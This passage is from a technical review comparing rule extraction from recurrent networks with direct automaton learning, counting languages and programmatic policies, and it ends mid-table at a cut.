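Forcada, Corbí-Bellot and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Neural learning of approximate simple regular languages* that such discrete methods are much better than recurrent networks at inferring automata from examples and "clearly outperform" them in space and time complexity. They presented this as background and did not test it. Omlin and Giles wrote that recurrent networks were not evidently the best tool for learning regular grammars, but they thought that networks under certain constraints might be competitive on very large grammars.

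Much later, *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) directly compared three kinds of learner, using random automata with 10 to 30 states and training each learner on the same labelled strings. One was DFA-Inductor, an exact method based on a satisfiability solver. Another trained ordinary recurrent networks of several sizes, picked the one that did best on longer held-out strings, and extracted an automaton from it with L\*, an algorithm that queries the network about particular strings.

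The third, DeepDFA, is a recurrent network built like an automaton. Its state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible automaton state, and it has a table of transition probabilities for each symbol. During training, a gradually falling temperature pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. By the end, the network is an automaton, which a standard algorithm then minimises. The table shows accuracy on strings three times as long as the longest training strings, followed by the average number of states.

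| Target states | Symbols | Exact search | DeepDFA | L\* extraction from a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100%, 7.8 states | 100%, 8.0 states | 99.9%, 16 states |
| 10 | 3 | 100%, 10 states | 100%, 10.6 states | 97.4%, 296 states |
| 20 | 2 | 100%, 14 states | 100%, 14 states | 99.9%, 197 states |
| 20 | 3 | 100%, 18.4 states | 99.9%, 18.7 states | 69.5%, 390 states |
| 30 | 2 | out of memory | 100%, 22.6 states | 99.9%, 77 states |
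| 30 | 3 | out of memory | 100%, 28 states | 61.7%, 373 states |

The learned automata can have fewer states than the nominal target because some of the random automata weren't minimal. The figures for DeepDFA and L\* extraction are averages over the best five of ten runs, which makes both methods look better than they would if all ten were counted.

For targets of up to 20 states, exact search was at least as accurate as extraction in every row, and it needs no network. In the first row, which is closest to the task of Omlin and Giles, exact search took 42 seconds and extraction took 124. With 30 states, exact search ran out of memory, while extraction still reached 99.9% for two symbols. An ordinary network can be useful where exact search takes too much time or memory, but DeepDFA did better than extraction there too.

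The L\* column also shows that large automata can be accurate. Automata with several times more states than necessary were right on 99.9% of long strings for two symbols, although very large automata were often badly wrong for three. The published tables don't give the networks' accuracy, so they don't show whether the three-symbol networks had learned the languages poorly or extraction had gone wrong.

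On the Tomita grammars, exact search and DeepDFA found an automaton of the right size every time. L\* extraction did so for every grammar except grammar 6, where its automata averaged 170.6 states instead of three, with a standard deviation of 374.7. With five runs, these figures are consistent with four correct automata and one with about 840 states. Comparing sizes across runs, as Giles and colleagues did in 1991, would make a single failure of this kind easy to discard.

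DeepDFA did not select automata by size after training. It had room for 100 or 200 states, yet the minimised automata were close to the smallest possible. This suggests that gradient descent can arrive at small automata without an explicit preference for them, at least in a network forced to become discrete.

### Wrong labels and missing short strings

Choosing the smallest automaton that fits assumes that the labels are correct. When some are wrong, an automaton usually needs extra states to fit them as exceptions. Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the training labels and repeated their tests. Exact search ran out of memory on every random target and on five of the seven Tomita grammars. For grammars 1 and 2, it found automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3, with about 95% accuracy. L\* extraction still reached at least 99.9% accuracy on all seven grammars, though its automata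 for grammars 3 and 6 had too many states.

A network that has not memorised the wrong labels can therefore supply cleaner labels than the training data. Forcada and colleagues tried to use networks in this way. They trained second-order networks with two to five state units on all Tomita strings of up to six symbols, after flipping between 1% and 5% of the labels. The networks first learned the simple rule behind most of the labels, and their state vectors formed clear groups. When training then pushed them to fit the exceptions, the groups dissolved and the networks made more errors on longer strings.

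To prevent this, they changed the error function during training. Once the number of strings the network classified clearly was about equal to the expected number of correct labels, they gradually added a second minimum at the opposite label. The network could then settle on that label for a string whose given label did not fit its rule.

They ran RPNI on the training strings before and after the network had relabelled them. For grammar 1 with 5% of labels flipped, relabelling reduced the average automaton size from 12.7 states to one, which is correct if the permanent rejecting state is not counted. This average covers only the 19 of 30 runs in which training succeeded. The method could also simplify too much. For grammar 4 with 3% flipped, about four of the 126 labels were wrong, but the networks changed almost 12 on average, and the resulting automata averaged 2.7 states instead of three.

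The presence of short strings also favours automaton learners. Soubki and Heinz tested RPNI, EDSM and a third state-merging algorithm on 1,140 regular languages from the MLRegTest benchmark. On average, all three were less accurate than the neural networks that earlier researchers had tested on the same benchmark. Even with 100,000 training strings, the three algorithms averaged only 65.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

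The shortest training strings in this benchmark have 20 symbols. When Soubki and Heinz added fewer than 1,000 shorter strings, the accuracy of RPNI and EDSM rose by almost 15 percentage points. A possible reason is that when every training string has at least 20 symbols, no state near the start of the prefix tree has a label. A wrong merger there leads to a contradiction only if two strings with different labels continue identically from the merged states to their ends, which rarely happens with long random strings. Little then stops the algorithm from merging states that should stay separate.

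Giles, Omlin and their colleagues used training sets that began with the shortest strings, which are the ones these algorithms need. Direct learning would probably have done well on their data, although they did not try it. The MLRegTest results show that this advantage depends on the training set. They don't establish that networks handle missing short strings better in general, because Soubki and Heinz did not retrain the networks on the enlarged sets.

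## Which of the network's answers the extraction uses

A network trained on short strings usually classifies them better than long ones. An extraction method that relies only on the network's behaviour on short strings therefore uses its most reliable answers. The extracted automaton classifies longer strings by repeating the same transitions, even where the network would have answered differently.

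### How few strings the search needs

In the grid search, each cell keeps the vector of the first string that reached it. The search is breadth-first, so it could not have reached the cell with a shorter string. For the hand-picked 000 network with $q = 3$, the five stored vectors belong to the empty string, 0, 1, 00 and 000. The search runs the network for one more symbol from each of them, so it builds the whole automaton from 11 strings of at most four symbols. It takes the automaton's labels from only five of the network's answers.

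A search that enters $n$ cells uses strings of at most $n$ symbols. If it enters one cell per state, it needs strings of at most ten symbols for a ten-state language. The training set that Giles and colleagues used in 1991 contained nearly all strings of up to nine symbols, so such a search would use few strings from outside it.

The search also has fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose each step of the network has a 0.1% chance of ending in the wrong region. A ten-state automaton over two symbols has 20 transitions, so the search gets them all right with probability $0.999^{20}$, or 98%. On a string of 1,000 symbols, the network gets every step right only 37% of the time, though later symbols may undo some of its errors. But a mistake in the search does more harm, because a wrong transition affects every string that uses it.

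This explanation depends on the network being less reliable on long strings, whether because of drift or for some other reason. Otherwise, using only short strings would have no advantage.

Vahed and Omlin's black-box method tests this idea better than the grid search does, because it uses only the network's answers to short strings. According to Jacobsson, it returned the correct automaton more often than clustering-based extraction did. So the answers to short strings can be enough to recover the language, without dividing up the state space. However, the test covered only one random ten-state automaton. The method is also hard to extend to longer strings or larger alphabets. With two symbols, there are 2,047 strings of length ten or less, and the number roughly doubles each time the maximum length increases by one.

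One could measure the effect directly by starting the grid search from the vectors the network reaches after reading strings of 100 symbols that return the correct automaton to its start state. If the network's reliability on short strings matters, the automata extracted this way should be wrong more often than those extracted from the usual starting point.

### Majority votes among transitions

When transitions between clusters conflicted, Wang and colleagues kept the most frequent one, as Schellhammer and co-workers had done in a 1998 study that Jacobsson describes. This can remove occasional errors in the network's steps.

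Suppose that each observed transition is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A majority of 11 observations is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong, which has the probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{11-k} \approx 0.0003$$

The vote would reduce an error rate of 10% to about 0.03%.

Real observations are unlikely to be independent. They all come from the same weights, and the vectors in a cluster lie close together, so the network tends to move them in the same direction. Strings that begin with the same symbols also produce identical vectors for those symbols, so some observations are duplicates. In the extreme case, all observations of a given transition are right or wrong together. If one transition in ten is wrong in this way, each observation is still right with probability 0.9, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many observations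 there are.

The majority transition can be wrong even when every observed transition is right. Suppose that, in a network for the 000 language, one cluster contains the vectors for both a single 0 and two 0s. After another 0, the single-0 vectors stay in the cluster and the two-0 vectors move to the rejecting state. Single-0 vectors are about twice as common in random strings, so about two thirds of the observed transitions on 0 stay in the cluster. Under the majority rule, the cluster therefore loops back to itself on 0, and the automaton accepts every string.

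Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, show that automata extracted by clustering can be less accurate than their networks. They trained 180 networks on random regular languages, using strings of up to 100 symbols, and applied k-means extraction to each. Among the LSTM groups with 100% average test accuracy, the automata agreed with their networks on 81% to 98% of the training strings, depending on the group. Some of these automata had fewer states than the target, which suggests that the clusters merged states that the networks represented separately.

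### A method that looks for disagreements

In the same work and in an earlier conference paper, Weiss and colleagues developed a method that aims to copy the network. It looks for strings on which the automaton and the network give different answers, and changes the automaton to match the network, without fixing a division of the state space in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) builds the method around L\*, Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher that answers questions about strings, and uses the network as the teacher.

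1. L\* runs the network on particular strings and records the answers in a table. Two prefixes share a state as long as the network gives the same answers after every continuation tried so far.
2. Once every state has a next state for each symbol, L\* proposes a minimal automaton that fits all the recorded answers.
3. The method compares this proposal with a second automaton, which it builds by breadth-first search over regions of the network's state space. At first, the whole space is one region.
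4. If the search reaches a string that the network and the proposal classify differently, this string is a counterexample.
5. Two strings may lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. Some continuation then separates these two states, so the method appends it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network's answers contradict the proposal, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the method splits it.
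6. L\* uses the counterexample to extend its table and make a new proposal. The loop ends when the comparison finds no conflict or the time runs out.

To keep the loop from ending too early, Weiss and colleagues also test each proposed automaton on one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, or on a small random sample. Every counterexample is a string on which the automaton and the network really disagree, so L\* adds states only when the network's answers require them. But the loop can end without proving that the two agree on all strings.

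The forgetful unit from the section on drift shows how this affects the gap. The unit should accept every string of 0s but rejects those with more than three. L\* first proposes one accepting state with a loop, which is the correct automaton. If this proposal is tested on 0000, which the unit rejects, the string is a counterexample, and L\* adds states until it reaches the five-state automaton that accepts only strings of at most three 0s. The grid search with $q = 2$ stopped at the correct automaton because it never tested 0000.

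### Correct automata that the network contradicts

Weiss and colleagues observed the same thing in a trained network. The language consisted of strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. An LSTM reached 100% accuracy on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the correct automaton. The method searched for another 85 seconds and found that the network wrongly accepted aca11, which lacks the digits 2 to 5. The method therefore rejected the correct automaton and continued. When it reached the 400-second limit, its automaton had 118 states.

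Weiss and colleagues found similar errors in two other networks that had also scored 100% on their training and test sets. The state counts below for the correct automata follow from the languages' definitions and include a permanent rejecting state.

| Language | States in the smallest correct automaton | States in the extracted automaton | A string that the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
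| Digits 1 to 5 in order | 7 | 118 | aca11 |
| Simple email addresses | 13 | 134 | 25.net |
| Lists in a simplified data format | 6 | 441 | a list with two commas in a row and no closing bracket |

The 118-state automaton agreed with its network on all training strings and on more than 99.9% of the other strings sampled, so its accuracy on these samples was within 0.1 percentage points of the network's. The email network classified all its training strings correctly, but the automaton extracted from it did little better than guessing on them. Trying to copy a network with complicated errors can therefore produce an automaton much worse than the network.

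In Weiss and colleagues' larger study, the less accurate networks produced larger automata. For ten-state targets, the networks with 500 state values per layer had 100% test accuracy, and their automata had ten states on average. The smallest LSTMs averaged 91% accuracy and the smallest GRUs 94%, and their automata averaged 68 and 76 states, respectively, when extraction finished or reached its 30-second limit. Weiss and colleagues report how often the automata agreed with the networks rather than with the target languages, so it is unclear whether the larger automata were more or less accurate than the networks.

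When a network has learned its language well, copying it and finding the correct automaton are nearly the same task. In 36 of the 54 random-language experiments of 2018, the loop ended with the exact target automaton. For the GRU networks trained on ten-state languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000, although no training string had more than 26 symbols. Their accuracies could therefore differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points, whereas Omlin and Giles had found a gap of 4.57 points at this length. The difference between these results can't be attributed entirely to the extraction method, because the newer networks also had a different architecture and about 16 times as many training strings.

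Even this method relies mostly on short strings. It searches breadth-first and returns the shortest counterexample, because Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the automaton much larger without helping it generalise. In the extended study, the average number of counterexamples used ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 across groups of networks, and none had more than 20 symbols. An error that appears only after hundreds of symbols could easily go unnoticed, and the automaton could then still outperform the network. The method removes the automaton's advantage mainly when the network also makes mistakes on fairly short strings.

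A less thorough search for disagreements would have left the correct seven-state automaton in place. But too little searching also causes problems. When Weiss and colleagues removed the random test strings and the large initial division of the state space, most groups of automata averaged about two states, although their targets had five or ten. Their agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%. How far the automaton should follow the network depends on where the network can be trusted, which the loop cannot determine.

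### Learning from a teacher that is only partly reliable

One solution is to tell the learner which answers to trust. Wu (2020), in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, studies a teacher that gives each string $x$ a score $Q(x)$ between −1 and 1. The sign is the answer (accept or reject) and the size is the confidence. For a recurrent network, Wu suggests multiplying the output by a factor that shrinks with the length of the string. The distance between the teacher and an automaton $A$ is the total confidence of the answers on which they differ:

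$$d(Q,A) = \sum_{x:\ \operatorname{sign} Q(x)\, \neq\, A(x)} |Q(x)|$$

Here $A(x)$ is 1 if the automaton accepts $x$ and −1 if it rejects $x$. The confidences add up to 1 over all strings. The goal is to find the smallest automaton whose distance from the teacher is at most a tolerance $\eta$.

Suppose that the total confidence for all strings of length $n$ is proportional to $0.9^n$. Strings longer than 43 symbols then have less than 1% of the total, so with a tolerance of 1%, an automaton may contradict the network on all of them.

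For the forgetful unit, this discount is too weak. Strings of four or more 0s still carry $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the confidence, so the correct one-state automaton differs from the network by much more than the tolerance. With a factor of 0.3, they carry only 0.8%. The one-state automaton is then within the tolerance, and it is the smallest one possible. But the network's answers alone give no reason to prefer 0.3, so the user must know from some other source, such as the lengths of the training strings, where the network stops being reliable.

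Even with the right confidences, finding the automaton is difficult. Wu first describes a fast breadth-first method that merges two strings into one state if the teacher's answers after them are similar enough. It never produces more states than the smallest automaton within the tolerance has, but the guaranteed limit on the resulting automaton's distance from the teacher grows exponentially with the square of the number of states. The method decides each transition using a single string that leads to the state, so a few wrong answers after that string can cause a wrong transition, which affects many other strings. The grid search has the same weakness.

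Wu's second approach uses general-purpose solvers. These keep the distance within a chosen limit, but in his experiments their running time grew at least roughly exponentially with the number of states. He tested them only on languages in which the number of 1s must be a multiple of some fixed number, not on answers from trained networks. It is therefore not yet known whether discounting long strings would make automata extracted from trained networks more accurate.

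### Students that outperform their teachers

An extracted automaton that beats its network is a student that outperforms its teacher. Researchers have found related effects with other models. In *NeC4.5* (2004), Zhou and Jiang trained an ensemble of neural networks, replaced the labels in the training data with the ensemble's answers, and added new examples that the ensemble had labelled. Decision trees grown from this enlarged set could generalise better than trees grown from the original data. This result compares trees with other trees rather than with the ensemble, so it shows that a teacher can improve the training data, but not that the student outperforms the teacher.

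Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) made the second comparison in *Born Again Neural Networks*. They trained students to match their teachers' output probabilities, and the students did better than the teachers on image classification. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so the improvement can't be explained by the student being a simpler kind of model.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) offer a mathematical explanation in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They analyse a learner that fits a function to numerical labels while penalising complicated functions, and then repeats the fit using its own predictions as the new labels. The simplest case has the same penalty strength $c$ in every round. One can split the labels into independent patterns, each with a number $d_j$ that is large if the learner can fit the pattern with a simple function.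 After $t$ rounds, the part of the labels that follows pattern $j$ has shrunk by the factor

$$\left(\frac{d_j}{d_j + c}\right)^t$$

With $c = 1$, a simple pattern with $d_j = 9$ keeps 90% of its original size after one round and 73% after three. A complicated one with $d_j = 0.25$ keeps 20% after one round and 0.8% after three. If the complicated patterns are mostly noise, a few rounds improve the predictions, although the learner receives no new information. Too many rounds also remove the simple patterns, and the predictions get worse.

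Part of this also applies to automata. A student's bias towards simple solutions can remove some of its teacher's mistakes. A coarse grid has this effect when it groups together vectors whose small differences would otherwise lead to drift. But too strong a bias does harm, as when the grid with $q = 2$ was too coarse for the 000 language.

The formula does not apply to automata. It describes numerical labels shrinking gradually, whereas merging two states can change the answers to a large share of all strings at once. Repeating the process doesn't help either, because exact extraction from a minimal automaton returns the same automaton.

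Mobahi and colleagues also address a different kind of error, explaining how refitting can remove noise from the training labels. Many of the networks in the extraction experiments were trained on correct labels and reproduced all of them, so relabelling the training strings with the networks' answers would have changed nothing. Anything such a network contributes beyond the original data must come from its answers to other strings or from the way its states group the strings it has processed.

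## Rules whose form matches the task

Extracting an automaton adds the assumptions that a fixed, finite memory is enough for the task and that the same symbol read in the same state always has the same effect. These assumptions aren't in the training data, but for a regular language both are true by definition. The automaton might then generalise better because its form contains correct information about the language that the network's form lacks.

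A recurrent network shares half of this assumption, since it applies the same weights at every step. The automaton is also limited to finitely many exact states. If this limit explains the automaton's advantage, the advantage should shrink or reverse on languages that cannot be recognised with finite memory.

### Languages that require counting

The simplest such language contains the strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, written $a^n b^n$, for every $n \geq 1$. For any automaton with $k$ states, at least two of the $k+1$ strings $a, a^2, \dots, a^{k+1}$ must lead to the same state. If these are $a^i$ and $a^j$, with $i < j$, the automaton gives $a^i b^i$ and $a^j b^i$ the same label, although only $a^i b^i$ belongs to the language. It therefore misclassifies at least one string of at most $2k+1$ symbols.

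The automaton makes infinitely many mistakes. From $a^i$ onwards, it goes through the same states every $j-i$ symbols, so $a^n$ and $a^{n+j-i}$ lead to the same state for every $n \geq i$. For each such $n$, it is therefore wrong on either $a^n b^n$ or $a^{n+j-i} b^n$. Adding states can only make the mistakes start at a larger $n$. An automaton that accepts exactly the strings with $n$ up to some limit $N$ needs $2N+2$ states, or 202 for a limit of 100.

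A small automaton with a counter avoids the problem. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes one with three states. It adds 1 to the counter for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and goes to a permanent rejecting state if an a follows a b. It accepts if it has started on the b's and the counter is at zero. It is correct for every $n$ because it adds 1 in the same way whatever the counter's value.

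Suppose a network had learned this counter perfectly, and the extraction grid had one cell for each count from 0 to 9 and a single cell for all counts of 10 or more. The search stores the vector for $a^{10}$ in that top cell and draws a loop there for further a's. The extracted automaton therefore treats fifteen a's like ten. It accepts $a^{15} b^{10}$ and rejects $a^{15} b^{15}$, while the network is right on both. A finer grid would only move the error to a larger $n$.

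### Networks that count further than their training data

Whether a trained network can count like this depends on its architecture. An LSTM updates its cell state by

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If both gates are fully open and $\tilde{c}_t$ is 1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell state is a counter. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so its state can't leave that range. To store the counts from 0 to 100 on one unit, it would have to put at least two of them within 0.02 of each other.

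Weiss and colleagues trained one LSTM and one GRU on each of two languages, $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$, with ten state values per network. All four could fit their development data but differed greatly on other strings.

| Language | Largest $n$ in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 100 | right up to $n = 256$ | accepts one b too many when $n$ is above 38 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 50 | right up to $n = 100$ | accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$ |

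They also tested the networks on 1,000 random strings per language in which each block was at most two symbols longer or shorter than a common length. The LSTMs scored 100% on $a^n b^n$ and 98.6% on $a^n b^n c^n$, and the GRUs scored 87.0% and 86.9%. If all five offsets from −2 to 2 were equally likely, about a fifth of the strings for $a^n b^n$ and one in 25 of those for $a^n b^n c^n$ would belong to the language. A machine that rejects every string would then score about 80% on the first language and 96% on the second, where it would beat the GRU.

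An earlier study found that LSTMs can count much further. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber wrote that, to their knowledge, LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn $a^n b^n c^n$. In a follow-up, *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (2002), Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained networks to predict which symbols could come next, including the end of the string, and counted a string as accepted only if every prediction was right.

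With training strings up to $n = 10$ and ordinary gradient descent, ten networks were right up to $n = 28$ on average, and the best reached 52. Training up to $n = 40$ was enough for perfect results up to 500, the largest value tested. The same study then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which uses information from all earlier training steps to adjust the weights. After training only up to $n = 10$, these networks were right up to 434 on average in one setting. In another setting, one network could still count correctly at 10,000. An informal rerun of the 2001 task, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, used another training method. After training up to $n = 10$, all five of its networks for $a^n b^n$ were right up to at least 65.

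Recurrent networks do not always succeed like this. Chalup and Blair describe a generally low success rate and severe instability when researchers used gradient descent to train simpler recurrent networks on counting languages. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) cites a survey of experiments since 1990, which found that the networks in all of them stopped generalising beyond some tested length.

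None of these counting studies compared the networks with extracted automata, but the argument about repeated states gives a lower bound on the number of states an automaton needs to match them. To match the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues up to $n = 256$, an automaton must reach a different state after each of the strings $a, a^2, \dots, a^{256}$, so it needs at least 256 states. If it is fitted only to the training strings, there is no data to support the last 156 of these states, whereas the LSTM gets beyond $n = 100$ by repeating a step it has already learned.

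Even the LSTM's count is inexact. Weiss and colleagues explain that its gates don't open fully, so it might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. The difference builds up until the network rejects $a^n b^n$ and accepts $a^n b^{n+1}$ instead. If this happened once the difference reached half a count, a failure just after $n = 256$ would mean the two step sizes differed by only about 0.002.

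Here too, a small error accumulates in a continuous state, and an extracted rule could correct it. If someone read the two steps as 0.99 and −0.98, rounded them to 1 and −1 and wrote down a counter machine, the resulting rule would be right for every $n$. It would generalise better than the network, as the automata did on regular languages, because a counter suits this language. Making the state discrete helps only if the discrete rule can represent the task.

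A network on a real computer has a fixed number of bits and therefore only finitely many states, so the assumption of finite memory is always true of it. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata. But a rule form that can represent a solution in principle can still be a poor form in which to learn it. A standard 32-bit number can count exactly up to 16,777,216 in steps of 1. The equivalent automaton would need a separate state for each count, and nobody could learn all of its transitions from short strings.

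### Automata from a network trained on text

Natural language is a messier test, because nobody knows the correct automaton or whether a small one exists. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues took 106 sentences from a primary school reader and replaced each word with a category such as noun or verb. With end-of-sentence markers, the text became a sequence of 643 symbols of ten types. They trained a recurrent network with nine hidden units to predict the next symbol.

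They then used k-means and majority votes to extract automata from the network. The table compares these automata with the network and with models that look up the most likely next symbol given the last few symbols.

| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| always "noun" | 30% |
| automaton with 6 states | 43% |
| lookup from the last symbol | 48% |
| automaton with 8 states | 54% |
| automaton with 18 states | 60% |
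| lookup from the last two symbols | 62% |
| network | 69% |
| lookup from the last three symbols | 72% |
| lookup from the last four symbols | 76% |

The best automaton was nine percentage points worse than the network. It also did slightly worse than the lookup from the last two symbols, which needed only 42 rules to the automaton's 62 transitions. Increasing the number of states to 20 or 22 didn't help.

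All these scores are for the training text. They show how much of the network's behaviour the automata lost, but not which model would predict new sentences better. The lookup from four symbols probably did so well because it could memorise parts of the text, and it might do badly on other text.

The experiment shows that extraction can reduce accuracy considerably on a task without a known small automaton. It does not show that finite memory was the wrong assumption. Schellhammer and colleagues had removed all sentences with relative clauses or more than eight words. Only finitely many sequences of up to eight categories exist, so a large enough automaton could handle them. The loss could equally come from the clustering or the majority votes.

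### Threshold rules, formulas and other programs

If the match between form and task matters, it should also matter for rules that aren't automata. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted rules of the form "if at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions are true" from networks that had no recurrent state and recognised functional sites in DNA sequences. For each unit, their method groups inputs with similar weights, replaces the weights in each group with their average, and drops groups that don't affect the result. It then readjusts the thresholds and writes each unit as a rule.

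For example, suppose a unit switches on when its weighted input exceeds 3, and its four yes-or-no inputs have weights of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1. Any two of the first three inputs bring the sum to at least 3.9, while one of them plus the fourth gives at most 2.2. The fourth input never changes the result, so the rule is "at least two of the first three".

According to the abstract, the extracted rules closely reproduce the accuracy of their networks, with no claim of higher accuracy. This is expected if rules need a new and correct assumption to be more accurate than their network, because an $m$-of-$n$ rule is very close to what a threshold unit already computes. The tests also used held-out examples from the same collections as the training data, where the networks were less likely to fail than on strings many times longer than those in training.

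A clearer gain comes from astrophysics. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a graph network on data from a dark matter simulation. It predicted how dense the matter is around each halo (a clump of dark matter) from the properties of neighbouring halos. One small network within it computed a message from each neighbour, and another used the sum of these messages to make the prediction. A training penalty favoured messages that used few numbers. A search program then looked for short algebraic formulas that reproduced what each small network computed.

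To test generalisation, they left out the halos with the densest surroundings, about a fifth of the data, and used them only for testing.

| Model | Average error on the training data | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula fitted the training data less well than the network, but its error rose by only 10% on the densest halos, while the network's more than doubled. The task involves no state that builds up over a long sequence, so the gap can't come from the drift found in recurrent networks. Short formulas like this one describe many physical relationships, so the formula's form plausibly matches the task. However, nobody knew the correct formula in advance, whereas the correct rules for Tomita's grammars are known. The main evidence for the match is the good result it is supposed to explain.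 The search also favoured short formulas, and that preference may account for part of the gain.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) uses a broader rule form. Its method, MIPS, looks for a way to map a recurrent network's state vectors to whole numbers or bits. It then tabulates how these change with each input, searches for short logical or arithmetic formulas that reproduce the table, and writes the result as a Python program. A formula such as "new value = old value + input" also applies to numbers that are not in the table, so this form can express a counter.

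MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks that recurrent networks can learn, such as adding binary numbers. The language model GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write programs for the same tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. This comparison measures how often each approach finds a correct program, not whether MIPS's programs are more accurate than the networks they were extracted from. The tasks were chosen because networks can learn them, so the programs have little room to be more accurate.

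### Programs that replace control networks

Some of the strongest claims that programs generalise better than networks come from control tasks such as driving, where a network or program (the policy) repeatedly chooses an action based on sensor readings. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers that made such claims. They argue that the reported gaps in generalisation came partly from differences in what the two kinds of policy could observe and in how well each had optimised its reward.

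Two of these papers come closest to rule extraction. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive in the racing simulator TORCS and searched for a program that imitated it. Their programs choose between standard engineering controllers, each of which sets an action from the difference between a sensor reading and its target, the sum of recent differences, and the latest change. In one example, the target for engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly at the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

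The method tries many program structures and adjusts the numbers in each so that the program's actions agree with the network's. It then picks the program that earns the highest reward and improves it, using both the reward and the agreement with the network. This is a second round of learning, like choosing an automaton by its fit to the training labels, so the program gets information from the reward as well as from the network.

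The programs completed laps on tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this was because the programs drove more slowly, not because they were programs. The networks were trained with the reward

$$\beta\, V_x \cos\theta - |V_x \sin\theta| - V_x |d|$$

where $V_x$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with $\beta = 0.5$, which makes speed less valuable when the car is off-centre. If the car points straight ahead at $d = 0.6$, for instance, the original reward is $0.4V_x$ and grows with speed. The new reward is $-0.1V_x$, so driving faster there costs the network reward.

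The table shows average lap times. Where the original networks did not finish, it gives the distance they drove before crashing. The last column gives the share of the new networks that finished on tracks they had not trained on.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 | 76% |
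| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 | 100% |

After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks generalised to both new tracks and were faster than the programs on all three. So a network can generalise in this task without being turned into a program. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would fail on new tracks too if the search could optimise them better for the training track.

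The percentages exclude the many cautious networks that never learned to complete their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and only four of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, so the 100% in the last two rows means four networks out of four. On G-Track-1, the programs were faster than the cautious networks and still finished on both new tracks in all three runs, whereas about a quarter to a third of the cautious networks failed, so slow driving alone doesn't explain the difference. Changing the reward closes much of the gap in generalisation, but training still produces a usable driver less reliably for networks than for programs.

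In a later paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Verma and colleagues again found that networks crashed much more often than programs on new tracks, though they thought the programs could still be much improved. The policies their method produced when it started from a trained network failed on several tracks, while those it produced from a very simple handwritten program often finished the difficult ones. Some of the programs' advantage may therefore come from what people already knew about driving.

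### Networks with the same inputs as the programs

Rajabpour and colleagues found an even larger effect in Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves and picks up or puts down markers. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), by Trivedi and colleagues, had trained policies on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and tested them on 100×100 grids. Their method searches directly for programs that earn a high reward, rather than extracting them from a trained policy network. The programs could use only information about the cells next to the agent, while one group of networks received the whole grid.

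Another group of networks received only the nearby cells, but had an LSTM to remember earlier steps. An agent with this limited view needs some memory because, on a staircase for example, its surroundings can look the same going up as going down. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a simple network that received the nearby cells and the agent's last action. The table gives the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, on the small grids and then on the large one.

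| Task | Programs | Network with whole grid | LSTM with nearby cells | Simple network with nearby cells and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
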